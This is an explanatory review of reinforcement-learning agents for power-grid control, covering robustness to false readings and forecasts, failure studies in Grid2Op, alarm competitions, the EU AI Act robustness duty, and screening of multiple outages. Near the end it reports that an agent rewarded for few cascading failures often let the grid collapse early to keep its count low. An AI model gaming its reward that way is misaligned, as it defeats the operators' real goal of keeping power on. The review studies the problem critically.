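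Suppose an agent with correct readings earns a reward of 100 an hour for ten hours. With false readings, it earns 100 in each of the first two hours, 40 in each of the next two, 70 in the fifth and 100 in each of the last five. Its total is 850 instead of 1,000, a loss of 15%. If 30 of its 120 decisions differ from those it made on correct readings, 25% of its actions changed. It lasted the full ten hours, so its survival is 100%. As for resilience, its hourly reward fell by 60% at worst, stayed below normal for three hours and then recovered completely.

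Another agent might earn 85 in every hour. It also loses 15% of its reward, but its loss is never deeper than 15% and it never recovers. The total reward lost therefore doesn't distinguish the first agent's short, severe loss from the second's smaller, permanent one.

A changed action isn't necessarily a bad one, as de Jong and colleagues found with their networks. Researchers can measure recovery only if the grid survives.

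### Calculated errors, ordinary noise and a wrong grid model

A 10% measurement error matters more for some quantities than for others. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, trained an agent to control voltages on a local distribution network with 123 connection points. Voltages there have to stay within 5% of their normal value, but the false readings could be off by up to 10% of that value, which can make a normal voltage look far outside its limits. By contrast, a line at 60% of its capacity still looks safe with a 10% error.

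This may partly explain why Chung and Zhang's agent coped so much worse with calculated errors than Tjhay and colleagues' agent did. Over 50 simulated days, Chung and Zhang counted 650 voltage violations with correct readings, 3,000 with a simple kind of calculated error and 5,437 with a stronger kind. For both kinds, they assumed an intruder with full access to the agent's network. They do not report results for random errors of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the harm came from the errors being calculated and how much from their size.

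The agent's average reward was −7.1 with correct readings, −23.3 with the simple errors and −20.0 with the stronger ones. The simple errors lowered the reward more but caused far fewer voltage violations, so ranking the two threats by reward alone would give the wrong order for anyone who cares mainly about keeping voltages within limits.

Chung and Zhang then trained new agents on false readings:

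| Agent trained on | Violations with simple errors | Violations with stronger errors | Reward with correct readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct readings only | 3,000 | 5,437 | −7.11 |
| Simple errors | 0 | 257 | −6.88 |
| Stronger errors | 0 | 0 | −6.73 |

Training on the simple errors removed most, but not all, of the violations under the stronger ones. Protecting the agents did not worsen their results on correct readings. Similarly, KAIST's agent had improved on an undisturbed grid after training against line attacks. Nobody tested the agents on any kind of error stronger than those in the table.

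Ordinary measurement noise seems to be much less of a problem. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a real German neighbourhood grid, with simulated future demand. The controller reduces solar output, car charging or heat-pump use when a voltage or a line goes outside its limits, and it has readings from only 10% of the connection points. It removed 98.9% of the total violation with perfect readings, and 98.8% with random errors as large as the instrument makers' specifications suggest.

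An inaccurate model of the grid reduced performance more. Hoppe and colleagues trained another version of the controller on a grid model in which the electrical properties of each line were typically wrong by about 5%, as can happen with old or badly documented cables. On the correct grid, this version removed 79.6% of the violation and left some violation in 301 cases, up from 60. The program that decides whether the controller needs to act missed 9.2% of the violations, compared with 0.3% for the original version.

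The faulty model made the lowest voltages look higher than they were, so the controller intervened too little. These errors were one random set, and another set might have made the controller intervene too much.

This also matters for agents that rely on a simulation check. In Grid2Op, the check normally uses the same grid model as the simulation being checked, so most published results leave out such errors. The Sim2Real track of the 2023 Paris contest was an exception.

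### Working from forecasts and partial reports

An agent may also have to act on a forecast because the actual measurements are missing or too noisy. In *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained five agents on true demand. Without further training, they tested each agent with true demand, with a forecast, and with a forecast that a filter had corrected. The filter keeps 50 estimates of the demand, moves them towards each new noisy measurement and passes their average to the agent.

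The grid was a simplified version of one from the 2021 competition, with 36 substations and a large battery. The agents set generator outputs and reconnected lines but could not reconfigure substations. Only 37 of the 187 numbers each agent received were about demand. The rest, including all the line loadings, stayed correct.

Under normal conditions, every run reached the limit of 3,000 steps (just over ten days), whichever demand figures the agents had. Hu and colleagues then made the swings in demand 40% larger than in training:

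| Demand figures given to the agents | Runs completed, out of 50 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 45 | 2,473 |
| Corrected forecast | 48 | 2,751 |
| True demand | 49 | 2,809 |

One run failed even when the agent had the true demand, so about four of the five failures with forecast demand were probably due to errors in the forecast. This estimate is rough because the 50 runs came from five agents facing the same ten patterns of demand.

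Simple rules coped much worse than the agents. Under normal conditions, a rule that adjusted generation to match the demand it was given lasted 679 steps with forecast demand and 2,106 with true demand. But the agents' reward had encouraged them to keep the battery about half full, while the rule ignored the battery's charge, so the difference does not show that learning made the agents more tolerant of bad data. When Hu and colleagues added battery management to the rule and gave it the true demand, it also completed every run. They did not test that version with the forecast.

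In *FLARE*, Subrahmanyam and Choudhary took away more of the information. They asked five language models to open and close switches to restore power on a local network after a fault. Every condition used the same 800 faults, but the quality of the reports about them varied. In the clean condition, every measuring point supplied a correct reading. In the worst condition, only a quarter supplied any reading, and customers' calls and fault indicators were often wrong.

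Each model's score is its regret, which is 0 if it does as well as the best plan found and 1 if it does no better than taking no action. The best model, Qwen 2.5-7B, had an average regret of 0.060 with clean reports and 0.089 with the worst reports. For Llama 3.1-8B, the average rose from 0.065 to 0.158. These are small models from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

Poor information caused only part of the models' regret. When Subrahmanyam and Choudhary gave the models the true state of the network, average regret fell by no more than 0.033 for any model and rose slightly for two. In their condition for outdated readings, the readings carried an old time label but described the current state, so the test was milder than its name suggests.

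A safety check blocked 15,706 of the models' proposed actions, 96.4% of which would have broken a physical limit. The check stopped every unsafe action, but it used the true state of the simulated network, regardless of what was reported. A control room that had lost its measurements would have no such check, so the result shows the value of an independent source of data more than the safety of the agents.

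### The EU's robustness duty

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, will require high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its surroundings, which include random instrument faults. These systems must also withstand outsiders who try to alter their behaviour, for example by changing measurements to cause a mistake. The article lists backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness. For a grid agent, this could mean handing control to a human operator when its readings contradict each other.

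Annex III of the Act lists safety components in the supply of electricity among its high-risk uses. An agent that relieves overloads could count as such a component, depending on its exact role.

The duty does not apply yet. An amending regulation postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026). The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

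Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum level of robustness, such as keeping 90% of normal performance. It leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in these provisions.

A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially listed, can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. By October 2026, only one such standard had been published, covering quality management. For the robustness standard, EN 18229-5, the German standards body DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry gives a project start date of 4 August 2026. That is sixteen months before the duty begins to apply. A separate cybersecurity standard reached public comment in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* listing.

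Some international standards are further along. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg, lists the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks as published and the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI as still in development. The first part of ISO/IEC 24029 surveys existing methods. According to Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* entry, the second part explains how to use formal methods, which can prove mathematically that a network has a given property, for instance that no error below 2% in the readings changes its choice of action.

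Such a proof would be useful but would cover only part of a grid agent. Even if the network's choice stays the same, false readings can still cause errors in the hand-written rules and the simulation check. A proof about a single decision also doesn't show whether the grid will keep running over the next hundred decisions. Testing that requires running the whole agent on a simulated grid with faulty readings, as Tjhay and colleagues did. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) proposes a shared set of such tests for power grids, robots and other critical systems, so that researchers can compare how much risk remains after each system's safety checks.

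## What forty thousand failed runs show

*Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization* (Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues, 2024) examines what ended agents' runs, which scores and survival times don't show. The researchers ran three agents on the 118-substation grid from the 2022 competition, which has a very high share of renewable power, and collected 39,635 failures.

One agent did nothing, and the other two used trained neural networks. Senior, a retrained agent based on Huawei's 2020 entry, acts when a line passes 95% of its limit. Its network ranks 2,030 substation changes, and the agent simulates them in that order until one brings every line below 95%. *HUGO* (Lehna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2024) introduced TopoAgent, which also acts earlier. Between 85% and 95%, it compares 500 layouts of the whole grid and moves towards a promising one, one substation at a time.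 Both agents reconnect lines automatically and return substations to the standard layout in calm periods. Neither redispatches generators or uses batteries, although the competition allowed both.

Each agent ran through 1,662 week-long scenarios ten times with different random seeds, for a total of 16,620 runs. Lehna and colleagues give only the number of failures, but dividing by the number of runs gives failure rates of 99.1% for the do-nothing agent (16,474 failures), 70.4% for Senior (11,695) and 69.0% for TopoAgent (11,466). The scenarios came from the competition's training data, so only the attacks, which depend on the seed, were new. The learned agents failed in about seven out of ten runs even though the patterns of demand and generation were familiar.

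### Five groups of failures

For each failure, the researchers took 13 measures of the grid one step before the run ended, including the number of lines out, the highest loading and the number of substations altered since the start of the week. They used a standard clustering method to sort similar failures into five groups, then named each group after its most unusual averages. The percentages below are shares of each agent's failures.

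| Group | Typical state one step before failure | Do-nothing | Senior | TopoAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many altered substations | 5.5 substations altered, 0.8 lines out | 10% | 61% | 58% |
| Many lines out | 3.9 lines out, highest loading 143% | 56% | 12% | 12% |
| Lower demand | Demand about 6% below its starting level | 26% | 19% | 22% |
| Higher line flows | Flows far above their starting level | 7% | 7% | 7% |
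| Higher generation | Some generators at many times their starting output | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The learned agents were good at preventing the ordinary cascade, in which one line after another trips. Failures with many lines out fell from 56% of all runs for the do-nothing agent to 8% for Senior and 9% for TopoAgent. But failures with many altered substations rose from 9% to 43% and 40%, respectively.

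### Did the agents switch themselves into blackouts?

The table's grouping cannot show whether the agents' own switching caused the failures. Failures in the altered-substations group came latest, after a median of 496 steps, and an agent that keeps the grid running longer has more time to alter substations. For example, a run that would have ended on Monday with four lines out may now end on Wednesday with six substations altered, because the agent kept the grid running for two more days. The agents also switch mainly when lines are heavily loaded, so heavy switching may be a symptom of a difficult week.

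The group's name also describes only its average member. The clustering put 1,573 of the do-nothing agent's failures in this group, even though that agent never reconfigures a substation. In 817 of Senior's failures and 646 of TopoAgent's, the grid was still in its original state one step before the run ended. Accumulated switching cannot explain those failures, although a bad last action could.

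Experiments that change how an agent switches are better evidence. In an earlier test by Lehna and colleagues on the 2020 grid, a rule-based program did better when it returned to the standard layout in calm periods. In the *HUGO* experiments, Lehna and colleagues retrained Senior to act at 85% loading instead of 95%. Its average score on the competition's test weeks fell from 37.13 to 33.07, and its median survival time fell from 988 steps to 806.

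So the altered layouts probably cause some failures. But TopoAgent also starts acting at 85%, and it scored 41.26 with a median survival time of 1,232 steps. Most of the layouts it used most often differ from the standard one in only one or two substations. Failures seem to come less from switching itself than from drifting into poor layouts through a series of actions that each make sense locally. To measure how often this drift causes failure, researchers could restart failed runs from shortly before the end, using the standard layout with the same demand and attacks.

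Some failures might also be artefacts of the simulator. In *HUGO*, Lehna and colleagues mention that the power-flow calculation sometimes finds no solution when the layout is far from the original, which ends the run. The error messages from the 39,635 failures contain little evidence that this was common. The calculation ran out of attempts in 27% of failures with many altered substations, compared with 25% of those with many lines out.

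In 2025, Hassouna and colleagues found a different software problem that affected agents just after an outage. The stored actions specified a busbar for every connection in a substation, including the end of any line that was out of service. Grid2Op rejected these actions, so an agent that had lost a line could no longer reconfigure the substation at either end of it. Removing the unnecessary instruction raised Senior's average score from 37.13 to 39.40 and TopoAgent's from 41.26 to 41.81. Chance could explain TopoAgent's gain and part of Senior's. But the failure study came before this fix, so some of the failures it recorded were probably unrelated to what the agents had learned.

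### An attack that no available action could survive

Line 93 on this grid connects substations 21 and 22, and the opponent often attacks it. According to Lehna and colleagues, the run always fails when this line is lost. Only one generator, at substation 18, can supply the demand in that corner, and the agent cannot disconnect customers. All the lines between substations 18 and 21 overload, and a cascade ends the run in fewer than three steps. The researchers call this a design error in the environment and suggest that Grid2Op let agents cut off some demand.

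Line 93 was out, or about to go out, in 4,057 of the failures, or 10%. The count was almost the same for every agent: 1,367 for do-nothing, 1,312 for Senior and 1,378 for TopoAgent.

That looks like the result of an unsurvivable attack, but the 4,057 failures were probably not all unavoidable. The learned agents kept the grid running several times as long as the do-nothing agent did, so they faced more attacks. If every attack on line 93 ended the run, they should have lost more runs to it than the do-nothing agent did. They may have survived some of these attacks, but more likely the count includes failures in which the line tripped from overload as part of a wider cascade, which would happen mostly to the do-nothing agent. Lehna and colleagues urge agents to prevent such overloads on this line.

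Even so, line 93 makes scores harder to interpret. The learned agents lost about 8% of their runs with the line out, and their median survival on the test weeks was very roughly half a week. An agent that never made a mistake would be exposed for the whole week, so on this grid it might lose around 15% of its runs this way and complete only 85%. Two equally good agents can also get different scores if the opponent happens to pick line 93 early in one agent's run and late in the other's.

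The line's disconnection does not explain most of the failures. Leaving out every run that ended with it disconnected lowers Senior's failure rate only from 70% to 68%, and TopoAgent's from 69% to 66%. Nobody searched for actions that would have prevented the remaining failures, so some of those may have been unavoidable too. Others may have been impossible for these two agents to prevent, but possible for an operator who could redispatch generators.

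A hopeless outage can also distort an agent's decisions. Hassouna and colleagues built a version of their agent that simulates single-line outages and prefers the action with the mildest worst case. They left line 93 out of the simulated outages because it could easily be the worst case for every action, and the comparison would then not reflect the effects of losing other lines.

### Seeing a failure coming

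An agent that cannot prevent a blackout could still be useful if it gave a human operator time to step in. Lehna and colleagues trained several programs to recognise approaching failure from the state of the grid. The examples were moments one, three and five steps before a failure, and moments of high loading that the grid survived. Half were survivals, so always predicting survival would have been about 50% accurate.

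The best program, which combines many small decision trees, correctly predicted whether the grid would survive or fail 87% of the time. It did equally well on the competition's separate validation scenarios. Its predictions were much less certain further ahead. Five steps (25 minutes) before a failure, it assigned survival an average probability of 38%. One step before, it assigned a probability of 81% to the correct answer, failure at the next step.

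Part of the difficulty is that the grid may show no signs of trouble until the opponent attacks. Of the 30 readings that helped the program most, 16 measured how long a particular line had been overloaded, so the program largely detects problems that have already started.

An accuracy of 87% is also less useful than it sounds when failures are rare. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 moments of high loading come shortly before a failure, and the program classifies both kinds of moment correctly 87% of the time. It would give about 17 correct warnings and 127 false ones. An operator who received about seven false alarms for every real one might soon stop checking them.

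### The 2021 alarm competition

The organisers of the 2021 "trust" competition tried to build this problem into the rules. According to Marot and colleagues, about 100 participants competed on the 36-substation grid from the 2020 robustness track. Agents had to run the grid for 24 test weeks under attack, raise an alarm when they expected to fail, and name which of three areas the trouble would start in.

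Each agent had an "attention budget" that represented the operator's patience. Each alarm used one point. The budget refilled at 1.5 points a day, up to a maximum of three, so an agent with no points left had to wait 16 hours before raising another alarm.

An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout, with 35 minutes as the ideal. Later than that, the operator would have no time to study the problem, and earlier, the warning would be too vague. Marot and colleagues print a formula in which the score falls in a straight line on either side of 35 minutes, but the scores they report fit a squared version:

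S = 100 · F · (1 − ((35 − t)/25)²)

Here t is the warning time in minutes, and F is 1 if the agent named the right area and about 0.67 if it did not. A warning 20 minutes ahead earned 64 points for the right area and 43 for the wrong one. An agent lost 200 points for a blackout without a valid alarm and earned 100 for completing the week, so it had no reason to fail on purpose. The total score weighted alarms at 30% and running the grid at 70%.

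| Entrant | Total | Running the grid | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xd_silly | 57.45 | 59.80 | 51.94 |
| SupremaciaChina | 47.63 | 54.69 | 31.17 |
| maze-rl | 46.81 | 54.18 | 29.61 |
| IndigoSix | 33.75 | 45.57 | 6.17 |
| lujixiang | 27.90 | 42.21 | −5.50 |

The alarm score is partly a second measure of survival, because every completed week earned full marks. The top two agents each completed 16 weeks and failed eight. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its failures, and the runner-up before four.

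Judging by the scores, only one of the nine valid alarms identified the right area, while random guessing would have got about three right. In six of the seven failures without a valid alarm, the agent's best-timed alarm came ten minutes before the blackout, just too late to count. Marot and colleagues report that these late alarms often followed an attack on a high-voltage line.

The winner raised 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the time it survived, and five of them were valid warnings. The runner-up raised 0.78 a day, or roughly 105, and four were valid. The other alarms weren't necessarily mistakes, since an agent may raise an alarm and then clear the overload itself. The winner limited its alarms by first searching for sequences of up to four actions and alerting the operator only if none would relieve the overload.

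In one January week, the runner-up used up its budget on an alarm 75 minutes before its blackout, then made a long series of changes that moved the grid far from its standard layout. Marot and colleagues doubted that the agent "knew" where it was going. The winner got through the same period with four actions and lasted until step 1,997 of 2,016, when it failed after a valid warning. The attacks may have disconnected different lines in the two runs, so they may not have been equally hard.

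### Active agents are harder to predict

Marot and colleagues also attached the same simple alarm rule to two other agents, neither of which completed any of the 24 weeks. The rule raised an alarm whenever one line was out and another was overloaded. It gave a successful warning in 14 weeks for a do-nothing agent, but in only 10 for an expert program that simulated its actions. Adding a check that simulated the loss of each attackable line raised these figures to 21 and 13.

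If no one acts, an overload after a line loss usually leads to a blackout. An active agent may clear the overload, so a good alarm has to predict whether the agent will succeed as well as how the grid will behave. This also casts doubt on the failure study's 87% accuracy, which Lehna and colleagues report for all three agents together. The do-nothing agent supplied 42% of the failures, so the program may well be less accurate for the learned agents, which are the ones an operator would want warnings about.

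In the 2023 contest, an agent marked the lines whose loss it might not survive, and did so before any attack took place. It no longer predicted when a blackout would come. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* gives a training reward for this task, which is not the contest's final scoring formula. If a line is attacked and the grid fails within an hour, the agent receives 2 points if it had marked the line and −10 if it had not. If the grid survives the hour, the agent receives −1 if it had marked the line and 1 if it had not.

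Let p be the probability that losing the line would lead to a blackout. Marking the line earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, and leaving it unmarked earns (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p. Marking earns more when p is greater than 1/7, or about 14%, so this reward favours caution.

An agent can answer this question by simulating the loss of each line in advance, without guessing when the opponent will strike. Answering it is also something useful the agent can do about an outage it cannot survive. On a grid with a line like number 93, a perfect agent would raise alerts about that line all week, although Artelys writes that a perfect agent should not raise any.

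Another approach is for the agent to hand over control when it is unsure. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes an agent for local networks that estimates the uncertainty in its proposed action due to limited experience. If that uncertainty is above a set threshold, a conventional optimiser chooses the action instead. This should help with unfamiliar outages, but not necessarily with the loss of line 93. An agent could meet that outage many times in training and be quite certain about it without ever having an action that works.

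## Dispatch agents and several outages at once

The loss of line 93 was fatal partly because the agents could not disconnect customers. Agents that can redispatch generators or shed load (disconnect some customers to save the rest) have more options, but these work at different speeds from switching and cost money. In most of the tests so far, only one line failed at a time, but a storm can take out several.

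### Redispatch as a control problem

A switching agent picks an action from a list, which on the 118-substation grid contains more than 70,000 topology actions. A redispatching agent instead chooses how many megawatts to add or remove at each generator, which means setting 62 numbers on the same grid. Generation has to match demand at every moment, so raising one generator's output means lowering another's. Wind and solar plants can only be turned down.

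Generators also respond slowly. Suppose an outage leaves a line with a 100 MW limit carrying 115 MW. A generator at the far end could replace that power megawatt for megawatt, but its output can rise by only 5 MW per step. Under Grid2Op's default rules, the agent can act twice before the line trips, which is only enough to lower the flow to 105 MW. Clearing the overload takes three steps, so the agent would have had to start before the outage. A switching action takes full effect in one step. Redispatch therefore depends more on preventive robustness than switching does, and preparing costs money even in weeks without an outage.

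### RL2Grid: standard algorithms on both problems

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) tested standard learning algorithms on both switching and redispatch in *RL2Grid*, a benchmark they designed with grid operators. It runs on Grid2Op and has 39 tasks, 32 for switching and seven for redispatch, on grids of 14, 36 and 118 substations. Each run lasts up to a month, or about 8,000 steps. The switching tasks range from 50 available actions at the easiest level to more than 70,000 at the hardest.

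The most successful algorithm overall was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far each round of training can change the policy. The table shows the average share of the month that PPO agents kept the grid running. For the switching tasks, it uses the 50-action version. The "waiting rule" is an activation threshold of 95%, and the "return rule" also restores the standard layout in calm periods.

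| Grid | Line attacks | Switching, no rules | Switching, waiting rule | Switching, return rule | Redispatch, no rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | No | 74% | 99% | 97% | 17% |
| 36 substations | Yes | 6% | 17% | 29% | 8% |
| 118 substations | No | 7% | 13% | 18% | 18% |
| 118 substations, with batteries | Yes | 4% | 18% | 28% | 25% |

On the smallest grid, redispatching agents lasted less than five days on average, far less than switching agents. On the larger grids, when neither type had rules, the redispatching agents did slightly to much better. They were never given a waiting rule, which had helped the switching agents on every grid, so a hybrid redispatching agent could probably do better than the table shows.

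Agents trained with two other algorithms, SAC and TD3, kept the 14-substation grid running for only 1% and 6% of the month when redispatching. Marchesini and colleagues don't report how long the grid lasts with no agent, but in Zetto and colleagues' tests a 14-substation grid with no agent lasted 10.5% of four weeks. If the two set-ups are similar, these agents made the grid black out sooner than it would have with no agent.

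The training settings may be partly to blame. The discount factor was 0.9, so a reward an hour away counted for 28% of an immediate one, and a reward four hours away for less than 1%. With the more usual 0.99, a reward four hours away would still count for 62%. An agent trained with 0.9 has little reason to start moving a slow generator in the morning to prevent an overload in the afternoon. The reward at each step was

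R = α · survival + β · line margin + η · cost,

where cost is zero or negative. For redispatch, the researchers set the weights α, β and η to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The three parts are on different scales, so the weights don't translate directly into priorities, but a heavy weight on cost could make an agent reluctant to pay for prevention. These were the best settings the researchers found in a limited search.

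On the 118-substation grids, PPO's redispatching agents survived 18% of the month without attacks and 25% with them. The attacks cannot have caused this improvement. The version with attacks also has batteries, and it has 91 loads instead of 99. Batteries may have helped the redispatching agents, which can charge and discharge them. But the switching agents with the return rule also improved, from 18% to 28%, and they cannot control batteries, so the grid with attacks was probably easier to run for other reasons.

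These survival rates also come from the end of training rather than a separate test, so they measure how well agents handled an opponent they had trained against. Marchesini and colleagues ranked the switching actions by how long each kept the grid running in normal conditions, so the 50-action list may leave out actions that help only after an outage.

#### Adding safety limits

Marchesini and colleagues also trained PPO agents under explicit safety limits, using the 14-substation switching task. One limit covered unmet demand and the grid splitting into islands. The other covered overloads and the lines that trip because of them. The training method maximises

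J − λ(C − τ),

where J is the expected reward, C the expected number of violations and τ the number allowed. The multiplier λ rises while the agent breaks the limit and falls once it complies.

The agents did much worse than ordinary PPO and still broke the limits often. Their overloads were more severe than those of agents trained without limits. The researchers suspect that the constrained problem was too hard to optimise. For example, an untrained agent may break the limit in almost every run, so λ keeps growing until the penalty far outweighs the reward for running the grid well. In any case, a penalty during training only discourages violations on average, whereas a simulation check can block a particular bad action.

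### Shedding load within seconds

Some emergencies last less than one of Grid2Op's five-minute steps. After a short circuit, the motors in air conditioners can stall and hold the voltage down for several seconds. Operators can restore the voltage by cutting off some customers, but they have to decide almost immediately where to cut and how much.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and Fast Adaptation for Grid Emergency Control*, trained an agent to do this on a standard test grid with 300 buses (connection points). Every tenth of a second, the agent could cut up to 20% of the load at each of 46 buses. Its reward was higher when voltages returned to 95% of normal within 1.5 seconds after the fault ended, and when it shed less load.

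#### How the agent adapts

The agent's policy takes as input the current measurements s and a short list of numbers c that represents the general condition of the grid. The researchers first trained the policy on 18 faults (nine locations, each with durations of 0.05 and 0.08 seconds) under four patterns of generation and demand. This took 11.6 hours and could be done a day ahead.

Shortly before real operation, when the forecast is better, the program freezes the network and searches only for the best c. It simulates faults on the forecast grid to see how well each candidate works. From the results so far, it estimates the reward μ(c) for every untried candidate and the uncertainty σ(c) of that estimate, then tries the candidate with the highest

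μ(c) + κσ(c).

The constant κ sets how much the search favours candidates about which little is known. The search is much faster than retraining the whole network because c is short. It took 14.1 minutes on a cluster with 1,152 processor cores.

#### The test faults

Huang and colleagues tested the agent in 1,440 scenarios, with 40 faults under each of 36 grid conditions. The faults lasted between 0.05 and 0.2 seconds, up to two and a half times as long as any in training. Some grid conditions were also outside the training range, with higher demand or a larger share of air-conditioner motors.

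The adapted agent earned a higher reward than an agent without the adaptation step in 94.69% of the scenarios. In 88 scenarios, or 6%, only the adapted agent restored the voltage as required. The other agent's failures in those scenarios were avoidable, since both agents had the same powers. Huang and colleagues don't report how often both agents failed, so the number of faults no controller could have handled is unknown. They also don't say how many faults needed any action. In an earlier test on a smaller grid by members of the same group, 498 of 960 scenarios needed no load shedding.

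It is also unclear how unfamiliar the test faults were. During adaptation, the program could draw on 102 simulated faults at 34 locations. All of these differed from the 18 training faults, but the researchers don't say whether the 40 test faults differed from the 102. The adapted agent may have trained on faults at some of the test locations minutes earlier, while the agent without adaptation had no such extra training. The one test fault they describe in detail was a short circuit at bus 26, one of the nine training locations, and only its duration of 0.15 seconds was new. In that test, the agent without adaptation failed to restore the voltage at 11 buses.

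The experiment is therefore better evidence that practising on the forecast grid helps than that an agent can generalise to new faults. Such practice is still useful to an operator, who usually has a good forecast an hour ahead but cannot know where a fault will occur. The faults were short circuits that varied in location and duration, and the researchers don't describe any of them as leaving a line out of service, so the results may not carry over to the loss of a line.

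The agent's main advantage over conventional optimisation was speed. An optimiser that repeatedly planned ahead with a grid model matched the adapted agent at bus 26, but it took 0.79 seconds per decision, compared with the agent's 0.009 seconds, and decisions were due every 0.1 seconds. Grid2Op's five-minute steps give an optimiser plenty of time, which may be why the competition winners could use one for redispatch.

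#### Newer work on generation and load

*Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience* (2026) applies a similar idea to restoring power to critical loads with fuel-burning generators, batteries and renewable sources. Its method trains a shared starting policy on many tasks, then adjusts it to each new one with evolution strategies, the method Baidu used in 2020.

De Jong and colleagues held outages of two lines back from training. If an agent adapts, researchers also have to keep such outages out of the adaptation stage and compare the agent with another that was allowed to practise on them. Otherwise a good score could come from a few minutes of practice.

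### Why several outages are hard to cover

A grid with n lines has n!/(k!(n − k)!) combinations of k outages. The table gives this number for the 14-substation grid, which has 20 lines, and the 118-substation grid, which has 186.

| Lines out | Combinations of 20 lines | Combinations of 186 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 186 |
| 2 | 190 | 17,205 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 1,055,240 |
| 4 | 4,845 | 48,277,230 |
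| 5 | 15,504 | 1,757,291,172 |

Training on 10,000 different outages would be far more than enough to cover the loss of each individual line on the larger grid. But 10,000 different pairs of lines would be only 58% of all pairs, and 10,000 triples would be less than 1% of all triples. The same combination can also be harmless at night and dangerous on a winter evening, so training on it once doesn't cover it fully.

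Even the opponent in the 2023 Paris contest, which could take out one line in each of three areas, covered very few of the grid's possible combinations of line outages. Its 22 target lines could form at most 392 such triples, or 0.04% of all triples on the grid, and 161 pairs, or 0.9% of all pairs, however the organisers divided the lines among the areas. An agent could do very well in that contest without facing any other combination.

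Finding the dangerous combinations is much easier than training on all of them. A computer could check every triple on the larger grid for overloads in under an hour if each power-flow calculation took 3 milliseconds, roughly the pace of van der Sar and colleagues' greedy agent on the 14-substation grid. Calculations take longer on a larger grid, but the job would still be manageable. Researchers could use this quick check to choose which combinations to test an agent on, since each test takes hundreds of steps.

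Random sampling is a poor substitute. If 50 of the 17,205 pairs are dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about three of them, and the average score will mostly reflect pairs of distant lines that hardly affect each other.

Single outages can all be tested, so they don't need to be sampled. On the larger grid, testing them all would take 186 runs for each pattern of demand. Marchesini and colleagues recommend that future simulators either do this or use attackers tailored to the agent, instead of relying on a random opponent.

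### An agent screened on up to five outages

Peter and Korkali tested every combination of one to five line outages on the 14-substation grid. They adapted contingency screening, in which engineers simulate a list of outages to find the ones that endanger the grid. Their agent has two policies, one for ordinary conditions and another that takes over when any line's loading passes a threshold. A graph network condenses the grid measurements into 128 numbers, which both policies use as input.

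An opponent then attacked at every step. The table compares the average number of steps survived, out of 100, with a ceiling explained below.

| Lines out at the start | No agent | Agent | Approximate ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.20 | 95.10 | 95 |
| 2 | 37.45 | 98.97 | 90 |
| 3 | 15.28 | 99.05 | 85 |
| 4 | 4.56 | 99.13 | 80 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 99.11 | 75 |

The ceiling comes from the layout of the grid. In the standard version, a single line connects one of the generators. Losing that line disconnects the generator, and under Grid2Op's usual rules the run ends at once, whatever the agent does. The line is involved in 5% of single outages and 10% of pairs, rising to 25% of combinations of five. Even a perfect agent would therefore average only about 75 steps after five outages.

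The agent's result for one outage matches the ceiling, but its other results are well above it. Peter and Korkali may have relaxed the rule or left out combinations that cut off a generator, although they define their averages over all combinations. Or the initial outages may not have taken full effect in the agent's runs, which would also explain why its survival barely changed between two outages and five.

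The description of the opponent is also inconsistent with the results. According to the printed formula, the opponent disconnects every heavily loaded line or, if there are none, every line it may attack. It was allowed to attack all 20 lines, so an opponent that followed the formula would black out the grid at the first step with no heavily loaded lines. The program must have used a milder attack.

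The agent's results are also puzzling because its reward strongly favoured doing nothing. Such an agent should behave much like no agent, yet after five outages it lasted 99 steps, while the grid alone lasted one step. The study is more useful as a template for screening agents than as evidence about this one. Peter and Korkali also describe no split between training and test outages, so even sound results would not have shown how the agent handles unfamiliar combinations.

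When they trained the agent to minimise cascading failures, it often let a single catastrophic failure end the run quickly. A collapsed grid cannot lose any more lines, so an early blackout kept the failure count low. They rewarded survival instead. Counting the customers who lose power would also avoid this problem, provided the count continues after the collapse.

### Storms and other common causes

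Some combinations of outages are more likely than others, and the outages in the most likely combinations often share a cause. Suppose each of two lines is out 0.1% of the time. If their faults are unrelated, both are out together 0.0001% of the time. Now suppose all the faults come from storms, which cover both lines 1% of the time and give each a 10% chance of being out. Each line is still out 0.1% of the time, but both are out together 0.01% of the time, a hundred times as often. With three such lines, all three are out together 10,000 times as often as they would be if their faults were unrelated.

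None of the opponents in these tests represents an event that disconnects nearby lines together. Marchesini and colleagues give bad weather as an example of what their opponent represents, but it disconnects a random line. Peter and Korkali intended theirs to resemble an evolving natural disaster, but it chooses lines by loading, not location. Their screening also gives every combination of lines the same weight, whether they share a row of towers or are at opposite ends of the grid.

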